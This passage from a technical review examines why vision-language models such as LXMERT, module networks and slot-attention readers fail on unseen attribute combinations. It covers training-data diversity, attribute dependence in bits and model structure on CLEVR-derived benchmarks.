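| Material and colour | 16 | −1.4 |
| Size and colour | 16 | −2.2 |
| Colour and shape | 24 | −0.7 |

The attribute types matter to some extent, since the gap for material and shape is four points larger than the gap for size and shape at the same diversity. Individual pairs differ even more, with gaps at a diversity of 6 ranging from −4.6 points for "large cylinder" to −14.3 for "metal cube".

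Berlot-Attwell and colleagues controlled for this problem by using only colour and shape. They built training sets with 4, 8, 16 or 24 colour-shape combinations, trained LXMERT from scratch on each with three random seeds, and tested it on held-out pairs. The gap on the complex tests was larger with fewer combinations. The attribute types were the same throughout, so the difficulty of colour or shape itself can't explain this.

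This is good evidence that something about the set of combinations matters. It is less detailed than the evidence from the main experiment, because the paper shows the gaps only in a graph and doesn't explain how the researchers chose which combinations to keep, a choice that turns out to be important.

### How much one attribute reveals about the other

Withholding one pair removes a larger share of a small set of combinations than of a large one. It removes a quarter of the four combinations of size and material, but only a twenty-fourth of the combinations of colour and shape. Size and material are therefore more strongly linked in training than colour and shape, so a model benefits more from using one to guess the other.

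Mutual information measures this link as the amount by which learning one attribute reduces uncertainty about the other. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues don't report it, but it can be calculated from the size of the grid if the remaining combinations are equally common. Discarding every scene that shows the held-out pair should leave them roughly so.

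If the held-out pair is "small rubber", the training objects are distributed like this:

| | Rubber | Metal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Large | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A third of all objects are rubber and two thirds are metal. Before learning an object's size, the uncertainty about its material is

1/3 × log₂(3) + 2/3 × log₂(3/2) = 0.918 bits.

A small object must be metal, which leaves no uncertainty. A large object is equally likely to be rubber or metal, which leaves one bit. Since two thirds of the objects are large, the average uncertainty after learning the size is

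1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1 = 0.667 bits.

Knowing the size therefore reduces uncertainty about the material by 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.25 bits. If no pair were missing, the reduction would be zero. The same method gives the other three values.

| Attribute diversity | Share of combinations withheld | Uncertainty before (bits) | Uncertainty after (bits) | Dependence (bits) | Pretrained gap (points) | From-scratch gap (points) |
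|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.918 | 0.667 | 0.25 | −13.29 | −13.78 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 0.971 | 0.800 | 0.17 | −8.18 | −9.32 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 0.997 | 0.933 | 0.06 | −1.47 | −1.83 |
| 24 | 1/24 | 1.582 | 1.534 | 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.67 |

The dependence fits the gaps well. A straight line through the pretrained version's first and last gaps predicts −8.2 and −1.5 points for the two in between, almost exactly the published values. Some of that precision is luck, given the failed runs. For the version trained from scratch, the same method predicts −8.6 and −1.7 points, still close to the published values.

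This doesn't show that dependence is the real cause. The dependence in bits is nearly equal to the share of combinations withheld, which is one divided by the attribute diversity, so explanations based on any of the three will fit about equally well. None of them can explain why "metal cube" has three times the gap of "large cylinder", since those two pairs have the same diversity and dependence.

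The calculation does help explain the effect of the easy rules that a missing pair leaves behind. Without small rubber objects, the rule "small objects are metal" has no exceptions in training. Holding out "cyan rubber" likewise leaves "cyan objects are metal" without exceptions, but the version trained from scratch then lost less than a tenth of a point. A perfect rule is evidently not enough to mislead the model. The first rule applies to a third of all training objects and the second to only a fifteenth, so a model gains much less from learning the second.

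The control with colour and shape doesn't rule out dependence between them, because reducing the number of combinations probably increased it. Four, eight and sixteen combinations could come from pairing two shapes with two, four and eight colours. With one pair withheld each time, the dependence would be 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06 bits, compared with 0.05 for the full grid. If the researchers instead kept more colours and dropped combinations at random, many colours would have appeared on only one shape, and the dependence would have been even stronger.

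Results on CoGenT hint that the number of possible combinations isn't what matters most. Its attribute diversity is also 24, yet LXMERT lost far more accuracy there than when CLEVR-HOPE withheld a single pair of colour and shape. In CoGenT's condition A, colour carries about 0.67 bits of information about shape if the three shapes are equally common. This dependence could explain some of the difference in accuracy loss, although the tests differ in other ways too.

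### More colours, with dependence measured separately

A better test would change the number of combinations and the dependence separately. The closest experiment is by del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*. They used CLEVR's code to generate scenes with objects' colours drawn from a set of 8, 27, 64, 125 or 216. As in CoGenT, they withheld some colours from cubes and cylinders but let spheres have any colour. They trained a transformer from scratch on 75,000 images, each with a written description. The model had to fill in words missing from the description, such as the shape of a large red metal object.

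With eight colours, the model named the right shape for 99.6% of cubes and cylinders in familiar colours but for 0.6% of those in withheld colours. Random guessing among three shapes would score about 33%, so the model was almost certainly inferring the shape from the colour. TbD-net had made the same kind of error on CoGenT, though less consistently.

Training on more colours changed this completely, but training on more data with eight colours did not help. The table gives accuracy in identifying the shape of cubes and cylinders in withheld colours.

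| Share of the training data used | 8 colours (%) | 216 colours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 2.1 | 43.3 |
| One quarter | 1.2 | 81.0 |
| One half | 0.6 | 88.4 |
| All | 0.6 | 90.0 |

Training on a quarter of the data with 216 colours worked far better than training on all of it with eight. But the right-hand column shows that quantity still matters once the data are varied. With 216 colours and an eighth of the data, the model hardly learned the task, reaching only 45.1% accuracy even on familiar combinations. Not every increase in variety helped much. Going from 8 to 27 colours raised accuracy on withheld combinations to only 1.5%, while going to 64 colours raised it to 48.5%.

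To separate variety from dependence, del Río and colleagues also built training sets in which some colours appeared on both cubes and cylinders and the others on only one of the two. Changing the proportion of shared colours changes the dependence without changing the number of colours. They measured dependence as normalised mutual information, which adjusts mutual information for how varied the two attributes are. Stronger dependence went with lower accuracy on withheld combinations, with a correlation of −0.79. At similar levels of dependence, models trained with more colours still did better.

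Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. The unadjusted measure also supports this. If half the colours appear on cubes and the other half on cylinders, colour gives about 0.67 bits of information about shape, whether there are 8 colours or 216. Since the dependence in bits is the same, it can't explain why accuracy rose from 0.6% to 90.0% between those two cases.

One explanation is that a long list of colours is harder to memorise than what a cube looks like. Del Río and colleagues tested a version of this idea, in which many colours use up the model's capacity and force it to find a simpler solution. If so, a smaller model should generalise better with only eight colours. But accuracy on withheld combinations stayed at or near zero when they shrank the model, and with 216 colours a larger model did better. Limited capacity is therefore probably not why more colours improve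 generalisation.

A simpler explanation for some of the improvement may be that many of the colours look alike. The 216 colours come from dividing red, green and blue into six levels each, so a cube in a withheld shade may closely resemble one the model has seen. This makes the combination less new than a red cube is in CoGenT. Repeating the experiment with 216 clearly distinct values of another attribute would help to test this explanation.

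Limiting each training image to three colours or randomly shifting all its hues also weakened the link between colour and shape, and raised accuracy on withheld combinations by up to about 15 points. Both changes worked best with 64 colours and had almost no effect with eight.

Image generators also benefit from variety. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* compared training sets with the same total number of images but different numbers of colour and shape combinations. Training on more combinations improved accuracy on the withheld ones, even though each combination had fewer images. Adding more images of each combination didn't consistently help. In a related test with about 15,000 images, accuracy was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average and 100% when it appeared in six or more. Adding combinations would normally also make colour and shape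 less dependent on each other, so this result doesn't separate the two explanations either.

The study also found an exception for combinations of shape and number of objects. Even when training covered three quarters of these combinations, shape accuracy on the withheld ones was 10.0%. In most of the images for the withheld combinations, the objects touched and merged into one, so the model failed at least partly because it didn't draw them separately.

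Uselis and colleagues report that image classifiers also benefit more from varied training data than from more of it, and Kapl and colleagues found that less varied training sets widened the gap in question answering.

### Varied questions instead of varied images

Variety can also come from the questions. In *D3* (Data Diversity Design), Rahimi, D'Amario and colleagues (2023) started with a training set in which each type of question mentioned only certain attributes. Counting questions mentioned only colours and sizes, as in "How many big red objects are in the image?" Questions about whether something exists mentioned only colours and shapes. The test swapped these pairings, so a model had to say, for example, whether a big red object exists.

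They then replaced 30% of the training questions with simple ones that mention a single attribute and cover both types of question more evenly. The total number of questions stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the questions' content.

A second training set contained questions about whether two objects share an attribute. In training, each kind of comparison used one attribute to identify the objects. For instance, questions about equal size always identified the objects by material. In the test, questions about equal size identified them by colour.

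The table gives accuracy on the new combinations. Vector-NMN is a network built from modules that match the steps of a question's program.

| Model | Two attributes, original questions (%) | Two attributes, with simple questions (%) | Comparisons, original questions (%) | Comparisons, with simple questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 33.6 | 64.2 | 49.3 | 56.3 |
| MAC | 46.6 | 71.1 | 53.3 | 56.6 |
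| Vector-NMN | 42.8 | 60.2 | 58.4 | 73.3 |
| Vector-NMN, given the correct program | 45.4 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 83.3 |

Every model improved, although FiLM and MAC gained little on comparisons. This is useful in practice because simple questions are cheaper to collect than long ones.

Harder questions, with two spatial relations such as "behind" and "left of", gave similar results. When Rahimi and colleagues replaced 30% of them with varied questions that had only one relation, accuracy on new combinations rose from 29.2% to 64.0% for MAC, from 31.3% to 46.9% for FiLM, and from 23.7% to 59.7% for a small transformer trained from scratch. Shorter replacement questions that kept the original link between question type and attributes made little difference to these scores, so the improvement didn't come from simplicity alone.

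With the original questions, MAC gave a number when the question called for yes or no, or the reverse, in about 48% of cases. It had apparently learned to infer the type of question from the attributes and relations mentioned, because that worked throughout training. With the varied questions, these errors fell to 9%. Much of the improvement therefore came from breaking the link between question type and content in the training data, just as lowering the dependence between attributes breaks the link between them.

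D3 is weaker evidence about unseen combinations than CLEVR-HOPE because its added training questions include parts of the combinations that were meant to be unseen in the test. For example, a simple question about whether there is a large object combines existence with size, which the original training set never did, so only the longer question is new at test time.

Rahimi and colleagues argue that variety can help without bringing the training data closer to the test. Their best evidence is that several models improved on questions with three relations when questions with one relation were added to the training data, even though the original two-relation questions were closer in length to the test questions. But this result concerns productivity, meaning generalization to longer questions, and it didn't hold for the small transformer, whose accuracy on the longer questions went from 45.2%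 to 45.0%.

The images also complicate the results. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues write that D3 uses the same distribution of images in training and testing, but Rahimi and colleagues write that the training images follow CoGenT's condition A and the test images condition B. If so, a model could fail on a new form of question, on a cube in a new colour, or on both, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between these causes.

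The effect also appeared in a larger model, MiniGPT-v2, which connects an image encoder to a large language model. Before any further training, it scored 34.9% on the new combinations with two relations. Fine-tuning on the original questions raised this to 70.9%, and including varied questions with one relation gave the best results. On TallyQA, a set of counting questions about photographs, MAC's accuracy rose from 22.9% to 34.4% when Rahimi and colleagues added questions with one noun to training questions with three or more. The test contained questions of all lengths, so the added questions may have helped partly by making the training data more like the test.

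The amount of data still mattered in D3. With 100,000 training questions, MAC did poorly on all but one of the mixtures of simple and complex questions that the researchers tried. With 600,000, its performance depended less on the mixture, and it overtook Vector-NMN.

Researchers had found similar effects in models that use only text. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023 on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "run and turn around right" into a sequence of actions. In one version, "jump" appears only by itself in training but appears in longer commands in the test. Models trained on more varied data handled such combinations better.

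In a recent follow-up, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) made over a hundred variants of SCAN and added adjectives, plurals and verb tenses to another set of sentences. Earlier studies had suggested that transformers can put a familiar word in a new position but have much more trouble with a familiar phrase. Moisio and colleagues found that variety was associated with better results equally for words and phrases. They attribute the earlier difference to training sets that had many kinds of word but few kinds of phrase.

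## Models with built-in structure: question modules and object slots

More varied training data helps a model handle new combinations of familiar elements, but researchers have also tried to build this ability into the model's design. Module networks assemble a small network for each question from reusable parts, and slot attention gives each object in an image its own vector. Modules can help a lot when a question combines familiar steps in a new way. They have helped much less with new combinations of attributes on a single object, and slots help with those only in some settings.

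### How module networks differ from FiLM and MAC

A module network, such as TbD-net, has a small neural module for each function in a question's program and connects the modules as the program specifies. For "How many cyan cubes are there?" it computes

answer = count(filter cube(filter cyan(image))).

The next question gets a different network, built from the same set of modules. Every question that filters by cyan uses the same "filter cyan" module, so that module is trained on all of them.

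Generic models use one fixed network for every question. FiLM uses the question to set a multiplier γ and a shift β for each image feature:

new feature = γ × old feature + β.

For example, a question about cyan objects might amplify the features that respond to cyan. MAC works in a fixed number of steps, 12 by default, and updates a memory at each one. It can learn to process one word at a time, but its design doesn't require this.

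Module networks can learn the two attributes of a held-out pair in separate modules, which should help them answer questions about the pair. If training contains no cyan cubes, "filter cyan" can still learn from cyan spheres and "filter cube" from gray cubes, and the network only has to connect the two to answer a question about cyan cubes. This can still fail, because "filter cube" may have learned to recognise cubes partly by their colour, as TbD-net seems to have done on CoGenT, or to work only with the outputs of the modules that usually come before it.

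### Trees and chains on SQOOP

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) built a very simple dataset called SQOOP to test whether modules make a model more systematic. Each image shows five characters at random positions, drawn from a set of 36 (A to Z and 0 to 9). Each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another, which allows 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. Both characters always appear in the image. When the answer is "no", each of them still has the relation in question to some other character, so checking only one of the two isn't enough.

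The training questions pair each first character with only a few partners. In the hardest version it has just one, so "A" might appear only in questions with "K". Training then covers 144 questions and the test covers the other 4,896. Every version has a million training examples, so only the variety of pairings changes.

When each character has only one partner, the first character determines the second. The dependence between them can reach log₂(36) = 5.2 bits, compared with at most 0.25 bits between the attributes in CLEVR-HOPE. SQOOP also pairs two objects in a relation rather than two attributes of one object, so success on SQOOP doesn't imply success on rubber cylinders.

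Bahdanau and colleagues used three modules, one for each character and one for the relation, and compared two layouts, or ways of connecting them.

| Layout | Computation |
|---|---|
| Tree | relation(first character(image), second character(image)) |
| Chain | relation(second character(first character(image))) |

The tree arrangement of modules solved every version almost perfectly. On the hardest version, MAC got 13.67% of the questions wrong and FiLM 34.73%, while the chain arrangement did barely better than chance. The chain still failed when training paired each character with 18 others, although it learned the task easily when training covered every pair. Using modules is therefore not enough, because how they are connected matters just as much.

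This is probably because the tree's module for the second character receives only the image, so it can't adapt to whichever character came first. In the chain, that module receives the output for the first character. During training, the first character is always the same partner, so a new partner gives the module an unfamiliar input. When Bahdanau and colleagues gave every module in the chain direct access to the image, the chain's accuracy rose to about that of the generic models.

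MAC's results differed sharply between runs, which its average doesn't show. In 3 of 15 runs, it got only about 0.5% of the questions wrong on the hardest version. In those runs, one step focused on the first character and another on the second, much as the tree's modules do. MAC can evidently learn the right solution, but it usually doesn't during training.

The comparison favours the tree, because the researchers chose its layout to suit the task. SQOOP is also easier than it looks, because it withholds pairs only from the questions, while the training images mix all 36 characters. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) withheld pairs from the images too. Each image showed only the two characters in the question, so each character shared its training images with just one other. The table gives accuracy on the new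 pairs.

| Model | Five characters per image (%) | Two characters per image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 84 | 66 |
| FiLM | 70 | 77 |
| Tree, modules with shared weights | 99.8 | 84 |
| Tree, modules with separate weights | 99.96 | 88.5 |

The trees stayed ahead but lost between 11 and 16 points. Their near-perfect scores on the original dataset therefore depended partly on leakage from images that showed the untested pairs. FiLM improved, perhaps because images with two characters are simpler.

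### When the model has to find the layout

On SQOOP, a researcher can specify the right layout by hand. The earliest module networks derived the layout from a grammatical analysis of the question, and later ones learned to predict it. To test whether a model could learn to use the tree layout on its own, Bahdanau and colleagues trained it to select either the tree or the chain, and varied the tree's initial probability. They tried Residual modules, which have separate weights for each word, and Find modules, which share most of their weights and use the word only to rescale features, much as FiLM does.

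| Module | Initial probability of the tree | Errors, 1 partner (%) | Errors, 18 partners (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 31.89 | 3.99 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Find | 0.1 | 47.54 | 5.11 |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Find | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.11 |

Models that started with a 10% chance of the tree mostly failed to adopt it, and they did badly on the hardest version. Bahdanau and colleagues consider even 10% a lucky start, since the number of possible layouts grows exponentially on harder tasks. Starting with a 50% chance worked much better, although the Residual model with one partner never settled on either layout. A chain can also fit the training questions, so training on data with little variety does little to favor the tree.

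In another experiment, they fixed the tree but let each module learn which of the three words in the question to use.

| Partners per character | Training questions | Tree with learned words, errors (%) | MAC, errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 27.19 | 13.67 |
| 2 | 288 | 2.82 | 9.21 |
| 18 | 2,592 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

Adding a second partner made a large difference. Nine of ten runs of the tree were almost perfect, and the failed run accounts for most of the remaining average error. Only one of ten MAC runs did as well. The more structured model needed less variety to find the right solution, so structure and variety seem to be partial substitutes here.

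### New forms of question

The tree's success on SQOOP did not carry over to longer programs. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tests models trained on CLEVR on seven new types of question that recombine familiar phrases. CLEVR contains questions with "or" and questions with "the same size as", but never both together. One of the new questions asks how many things are either cubes or cylinders of the same size as the red object. The images are ordinary CLEVR scenes, so only the form of the question is new.

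Tensor-NMN, the 2017 program-based model, scored 44.8% on this type even when the researchers gave it the correct program. In six of the seven tests, it was less accurate than on the most similar CLEVR questions. FiLM scored 34.4% on the same type and MAC 75.2%.

Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the problem was what the modules pass to each other. In Tensor-NMN, each module passes a whole grid of features to the next, so modules can learn to exchange information in ways that work only with the modules they are usually connected to. They built Vector-NMN, whose modules pass on a single vector and each take the image as input again. When given the correct programs, it scored 91.5% on the "or" questions. But a module network can generalize only as systematically as the program generator that decides how to connect its modules. Vector-NMN's generator was an ordinary language network that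 often failed on the new wording, so the model scored only 64.9% when it had to generate the programs itself.

### How finely to divide the work

A designer also has to decide how much each module should do. One module could handle every attribute, each attribute, such as colour or shape, could have its own module, or each value of an attribute could have its own. D'Amario and colleagues compared these options on images of handwritten digits with 450 combinations of number, colour, size and brightness. They applied each option separately to the three stages of the network: the image encoder, the modules in the middle and the final classifier.

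All the designs scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new combinations, the best design had a separate image encoder for each group of tasks, such as one for colours and one for digits. Some of the differences between designs were about 15 points. Dividing the encoder further, down to single values, worked less well, as did keeping a single encoder and dividing both the middle modules and the classifier into groups. Training on ten times as much data with the same combinations did not raise accuracy.

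They then gave Vector-NMN eight image encoders, one per group of tasks, and trained it on CoGenT's condition A with the correct programs.

| Vector-NMN | Condition A (%) | Condition B (%) | Colour questions in B (%) | Shape questions in B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image encoder | 98.0 | 73.2 | 60 | 40 |
| One encoder per group of tasks | 94.4 | 77.3 | 67 | 52 |

The models recognise cubes and cylinders less often than their scores on shape questions suggest. About a third of the objects in condition B are spheres, so a model that recognised every sphere but inferred all other shapes from colour would score about 33%. FiLM and MAC both scored about 36%. If Vector-NMN recognised every sphere, it recognised about 10% of the cubes and cylinders with one encoder and 28% with eight.

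The improvement is real but small, perhaps because a separate shape encoder can still use colour to recognise shapes. It no longer has to help answer questions about colour, but in condition A colour is still enough to tell every cube from every cylinder.

However, the divided encoder lowered accuracy on condition A by 3.6 points. When D'Amario and colleagues trained the same design on CLEVR, it did worse than the ordinary Vector-NMN on all seven CLOSURE tests, scoring 70.3% compared with 91.5% on the "or" questions above. They suggest that with more modules, the network built for a new form of question is less similar to those built during training.

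### Modules made from transformers

The module networks above use older image-processing layers, so a weak result might come from those layers rather than the modular design. *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues, 2022) removes this doubt by making each module a single transformer layer. A program with ten functions becomes a transformer with ten layers, each trained for its own function. The paper compares this design with an ordinary 12-layer transformer trained both on the questions and on the correct programs.

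| Model | CoGenT A (%) | CoGenT B (%) | CLEVR (%) | CLOSURE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 97.5 | 78.9 | 97.4 | 57.4 |
| Transformer given the program | 97.4 | 81.7 | 97.1 | 64.5 |
| Transformer modules, chain | 97.9 | 80.6 | 98.0 | 90.9 |
| Transformer modules, tree | 98.0 | 80.1 | 97.9 | 95.4 |
| Vector-NMN | 98.0 | 73.2 | 98.0 | 94.4 |

On CLOSURE, modules added more than 25 points to a transformer that already had the program, but they added nothing on CoGenT's new combinations of colour and shape.

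The CLOSURE result depends on giving each module a fixed function. When Yamada and colleagues instead assigned modules by their position in the program, accuracy fell to 68.4%. A version with 12 specialised modules, which gave it about as many parameters as the ordinary transformer, scored 93.7%.

Changing the image features did help on condition B. The models in the table use a grid of features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. When Yamada and colleagues switched to an object detector trained on Visual Genome, the dataset also used to train LXMERT's detector, the ordinary transformer rose from 78.9% to 87.5% and the tree of modules from 80.1% to 86.4%. The transformer given the program reached 88.7%, about the same as DEAL.

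They attribute these gains to pretraining, and leakage is an obvious possibility, since the photographs may show many of the withheld combinations. But the switch also changed what each vector covers. The detector supplies one vector per region, and a region often contains a whole object, whereas a grid cell may contain half a cube and some background. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

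### Tensor-NMN on CLEVR-HOPE

CLEVR-HOPE tests modules more directly, because it withholds one pair at a time from both images and questions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues trained Tensor-NMN for only six of the 29 pairs, those from the large cyan rubber cylinder, with three runs for each. The table shows Tensor-NMN's results on the complex tests after training on the full data, next to the gaps for the LXMERT version trained from scratch.

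| Held-out pair | Attribute diversity | Seen pairs (%) | Unseen pair (%) | Tensor-NMN gap (points) | LXMERT gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan cylinder | 24 | 90.43 | 90.43 | 0.00 | +0.17 |
| Large cyan | 16 | 90.54 | 88.26 | −2.28 | −1.05 |
| Cyan rubber | 16 | 90.72 | 88.30 | −2.42 | −0.08 |
| Large cylinder | 6 | 90.64 | 83.00 | −7.64 | −4.62 |
| Rubber cylinder | 6 | 90.54 | 81.73 | −8.81 | −11.13 |
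| Large rubber | 4 | 89.30 | 74.04 | −15.27 | −10.33 |

Tensor-NMN filters by material and by shape in separate modules, yet its gap averaged about 6.1 points over these six pairs, compared with 4.5 for LXMERT. The six include only one pair at each end of the scale, so Tensor-NMN's results are weaker evidence of a link between gaps and attribute diversity than LXMERT's results on all 29 pairs.

More data affected the two models in much the same way. As Tensor-NMN's training set grew from 400,000 to 560,000 examples, its gap for "cyan cylinder" closed from −1.66 points to zero, but its gap for "large rubber" widened from −9.54 to −15.27. A modular model evidently still needs varied training data.

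"Rubber cylinder" is a partial exception. On the minimal unseen-pair test, Tensor-NMN averaged 90.70% for this pair, against about 80% for both versions of LXMERT. Assuming no model misidentified other objects as rubber cylinders, Tensor-NMN recognised about 63% of the rubber cylinders, roughly three times as many as LXMERT. But its runs varied by almost five points, and it scored only 77.03% on "large rubber", close to what a model that only memorises would score.

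The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modules, because LXMERT receives its image features from a detector while Tensor-NMN uses an ImageNet network. Tensor-NMN also learns more slowly. With 200,000 examples, it answered about 51% of the complex seen-pair questions correctly, compared with 88% for LXMERT trained from scratch. Because Tensor-NMN generates its own programs, an unfamiliar phrase such as "large rubber" could also lead it to build the wrong network before it processes the image. Testing it again with the correct programs, as in the CLOSURE experiments, would show how much of the gap comes from program errors.

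### One vector for each object

Slot attention builds structure into the image features instead of the question. An ordinary vision encoder first cuts the image into a grid of patches and describes each with a vector. Slot attention then condenses these vectors, known as dense features, into a few vectors called slots, ideally one per object plus one for the background.

It does this by making the slots compete for patches. If *a* is the matching score between a patch and a slot, then for each patch

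weight of slot *k* = exp(*a*ₖ) / sum of exp(*a*) over all slots.

The weights for each patch add up to 1 across the slots, so a patch that goes mostly to one slot contributes little to the others. In LXMERT's attention, each word's weights add up to 1 across the regions, so several words can draw on the same region without competing. Each slot then updates itself using a weighted average of its patches, and the process repeats, typically three times. Kapl and colleagues compare this process to a soft version of k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters.

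The model learns its slots without labels. A decoder has to reconstruct all the dense features from the slots alone, and the easiest way to fit a scene into a few vectors is often to give each object its own. This separates a rubber cylinder's material from that of the metal cube beside it, but the cylinder's material and shape share a slot and may still be entangled.

### Slots against dense features

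Kapl and colleagues tested whether slots improve question answering on new combinations of attributes. They built three synthetic worlds and reserved 20% of the possible objects in each for testing. They used the rest to make an easy, a medium and a hard training set, with fewer kinds of object in each harder set.

| World | Attributes | Possible objects | Share in training: easy, medium, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
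| CLEVRTex | 8 shapes, 3 sizes, 8 materials | 192 | 80%, 40%, 20% |
| Super-CLEVR | 21 vehicles, 2 sizes, 2 materials, 8 colours, 4 textures | 2,688 | 10%, 5%, 1% |
| MOVi-C | 36 household objects, 3 sizes | 108 | 80%, 40%, 20% |

Super-CLEVR has smaller shares because models did as well on new objects as on familiar ones with the usual shares. Each training set has 40,000 images of three to six objects, with about 42 questions per image.

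The hard sets differ from the easy ones in what they test as well as in difficulty. When a whole object is withheld, its pairs of attributes can still appear in training as parts of other objects. If the objects were chosen at random, the pair of shape and material is missing from training for only about 4% of CLEVRTex's test objects in the easy version, but for almost two thirds in the hard one. The hard version is therefore much closer to a test of held-out pairs. In MOVi-C, objects have only two attributes, so every withheld object is a held-out pair.

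Kapl and colleagues took dense features from two widely used pretrained encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, and trained slots on top of each. Any leakage from pretraining is therefore common to both kinds of feature, which makes the comparison cleaner than replacing grid features with a detector's. A transformer with either two or five layers, trained from scratch, then took the features and the question as input and selected an answer.

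DINOv2 produces 256 vectors per image and the slot version only seven, so the downstream model needs much less computation to process the slots. To compare features of equal size, the researchers also compressed the dense DINOv2 features to seven vectors and expanded the slots to 256, using an extra attention layer. The table gives accuracy in percent on CLEVRTex's withheld objects. A model given only the question scored about 42%.

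| Features | Vectors | Small reader: easy | Medium | Hard | Larger reader: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Slots | 7 | 76.5 | 71.2 | 55.6 | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| Dense, compressed | 7 | 68.4 | 54.1 | 47.7 | 78.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 |
| Slots, expanded | 256 | 69.6 | 68.7 | 51.0 | 79.5 | 70.1 | 54.0 |

With the small reader, slots added 7.0, 12.3 and 5.6 points on the easy, medium and hard sets. With the larger one, dense features were 2.9 points better on the easy set, slots were 3.0 points better on the medium set, and the two tied on the hard set. Slots scored higher in every column at seven vectors each, but at 256 they kept a clear lead only on the medium set with the small reader, so their main advantage is that they hold useful information in few vectors.

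The reversal on the easy set may also be specific to using seven slots. With 11 slots, the larger reader scored 85.7% on that set, slightly ahead of the dense features.

The differences were small in the other two worlds, Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C, where slots changed DINOv2's accuracy by −0.3 to +1.6 points with the small reader. SigLIP2 showed a similar pattern with somewhat larger gains, up to 9.8 points on CLEVRTex and 3.7 elsewhere.

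Higher accuracy on withheld objects doesn't necessarily mean greater systematicity, because slots also raised the small reader's accuracy on familiar objects. Subtracting accuracy on familiar objects from accuracy on withheld objects gives these gaps on CLEVRTex, in percentage points.

| Features and reader | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, small reader | −4.4 | −17.8 | −32.6 |
| Slots, small reader | −2.5 | −11.7 | −29.8 |
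| Dense, larger reader | −5.5 | −23.1 | −37.5 |
| Slots, larger reader | −5.1 | −16.6 | −34.7 |

Slots narrowed the gap in every case, but by less than they raised accuracy on unseen combinations. With the small reader on the easy set, they added 7.0 points on unseen combinations and about five on familiar objects, so the gap narrowed by only about two points. On the hard set, a gap of about 30 points or more remained with either reader.

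Kapl and colleagues also trained the slots for 300,000 steps on images from each training set, an advantage the dense encoders didn't have. An ordinary attention layer trained the same way performed worse than the slots, which suggests that the extra training alone doesn't explain the result. They caution, however, that the attention layer may have needed more tuning.

Slots look best when computing power or data is limited. On Super-CLEVR's easy set, the larger reader needed 1.5 times as much computation with dense features to match the best score with slots. With three times as much, it scored 3.5 points higher than with slots. On the hard set, dense features did not beat slots even with three times the computation. These figures count only the reader's computation, not the computation used to train the slots.

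With fewer training images, slots usually still outperformed dense features, which matched them only when the training set was large and varied. But the variety of the training images mattered more than the choice of features. For nearly all the models, training on about 16,000 images from the easy set gave results at least as good as training on 40,000 from the medium set.

### A reader that receives the true properties

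Kapl and colleagues also trained readers that received the correct properties of every visible object instead of image features, as if from a perfect vision system. The table gives the larger reader's accuracy.

| World | Withheld objects: easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | Familiar objects, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 99.2 | 97.5 | 76.2 | 99.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | 93.3 | 91.6 | 67.0 | 97.1 |
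| MOVi-C | 96.3 | 84.2 | 78.8 | 98.7 |

On hard CLEVRTex, this reader lost 23 points on new objects. It couldn't have misidentified anything, so the loss must come from how it learned to use the properties. The hard training set contains only about 38 kinds of object, so each shape occurs with about five of the 24 possible combinations of size and material. A reader can fit the training data with rules that rely on these regularities, even when its input includes the correct material.

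Better vision alone would therefore probably not close the gap on the hard sets. The readers with image features lost 30 to 38 points on those sets, so poor recognition seems to add to the problem, although the two kinds of error may overlap. LXMERT's results are consistent with this explanation, since its detector's features contain enough information to recognise rubber cylinders when training includes them.

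The neural-symbolic system of Yi and colleagues, which lost 36 points on CoGenT, has the opposite design to this reader, because it learns to recognise objects but reasons with ordinary program code. In both systems, the loss arose in the part that learned from data in which some attributes predicted others.

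## How features must be arranged for unseen combinations to be read correctly

LXMERT misread many rubber cylinders after training without any, even though its detector supplied enough information to recognise them. Features can evidently contain the right information arranged in a way that doesn't carry over to new combinations. The arrangement would carry over if each attribute value always contributed the same vector, whatever it appeared with.

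### One vector for each attribute value

This arrangement is linear factorisation: the feature vector of a combination is the sum of one vector per attribute value. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, give the general form. For an object with *m* attributes, whose values are *z*₁ to *z*ₘ,

features(*z*₁, …, *z*ₘ) = *v*(*z*₁) + … + *v*(*z*ₘ).

A red cube's features would therefore be *v*(red) + *v*(cube). Suppose a model describes each object with just two numbers and has these features for three familiar objects:

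| Object | Features |
|---|---|
| Red cube | (4, 1) |
| Blue cube | (1, 1) |
| Blue sphere | (1, 3) |

If the features are factored, they also determine the vector of a red sphere, which the model has never seen:

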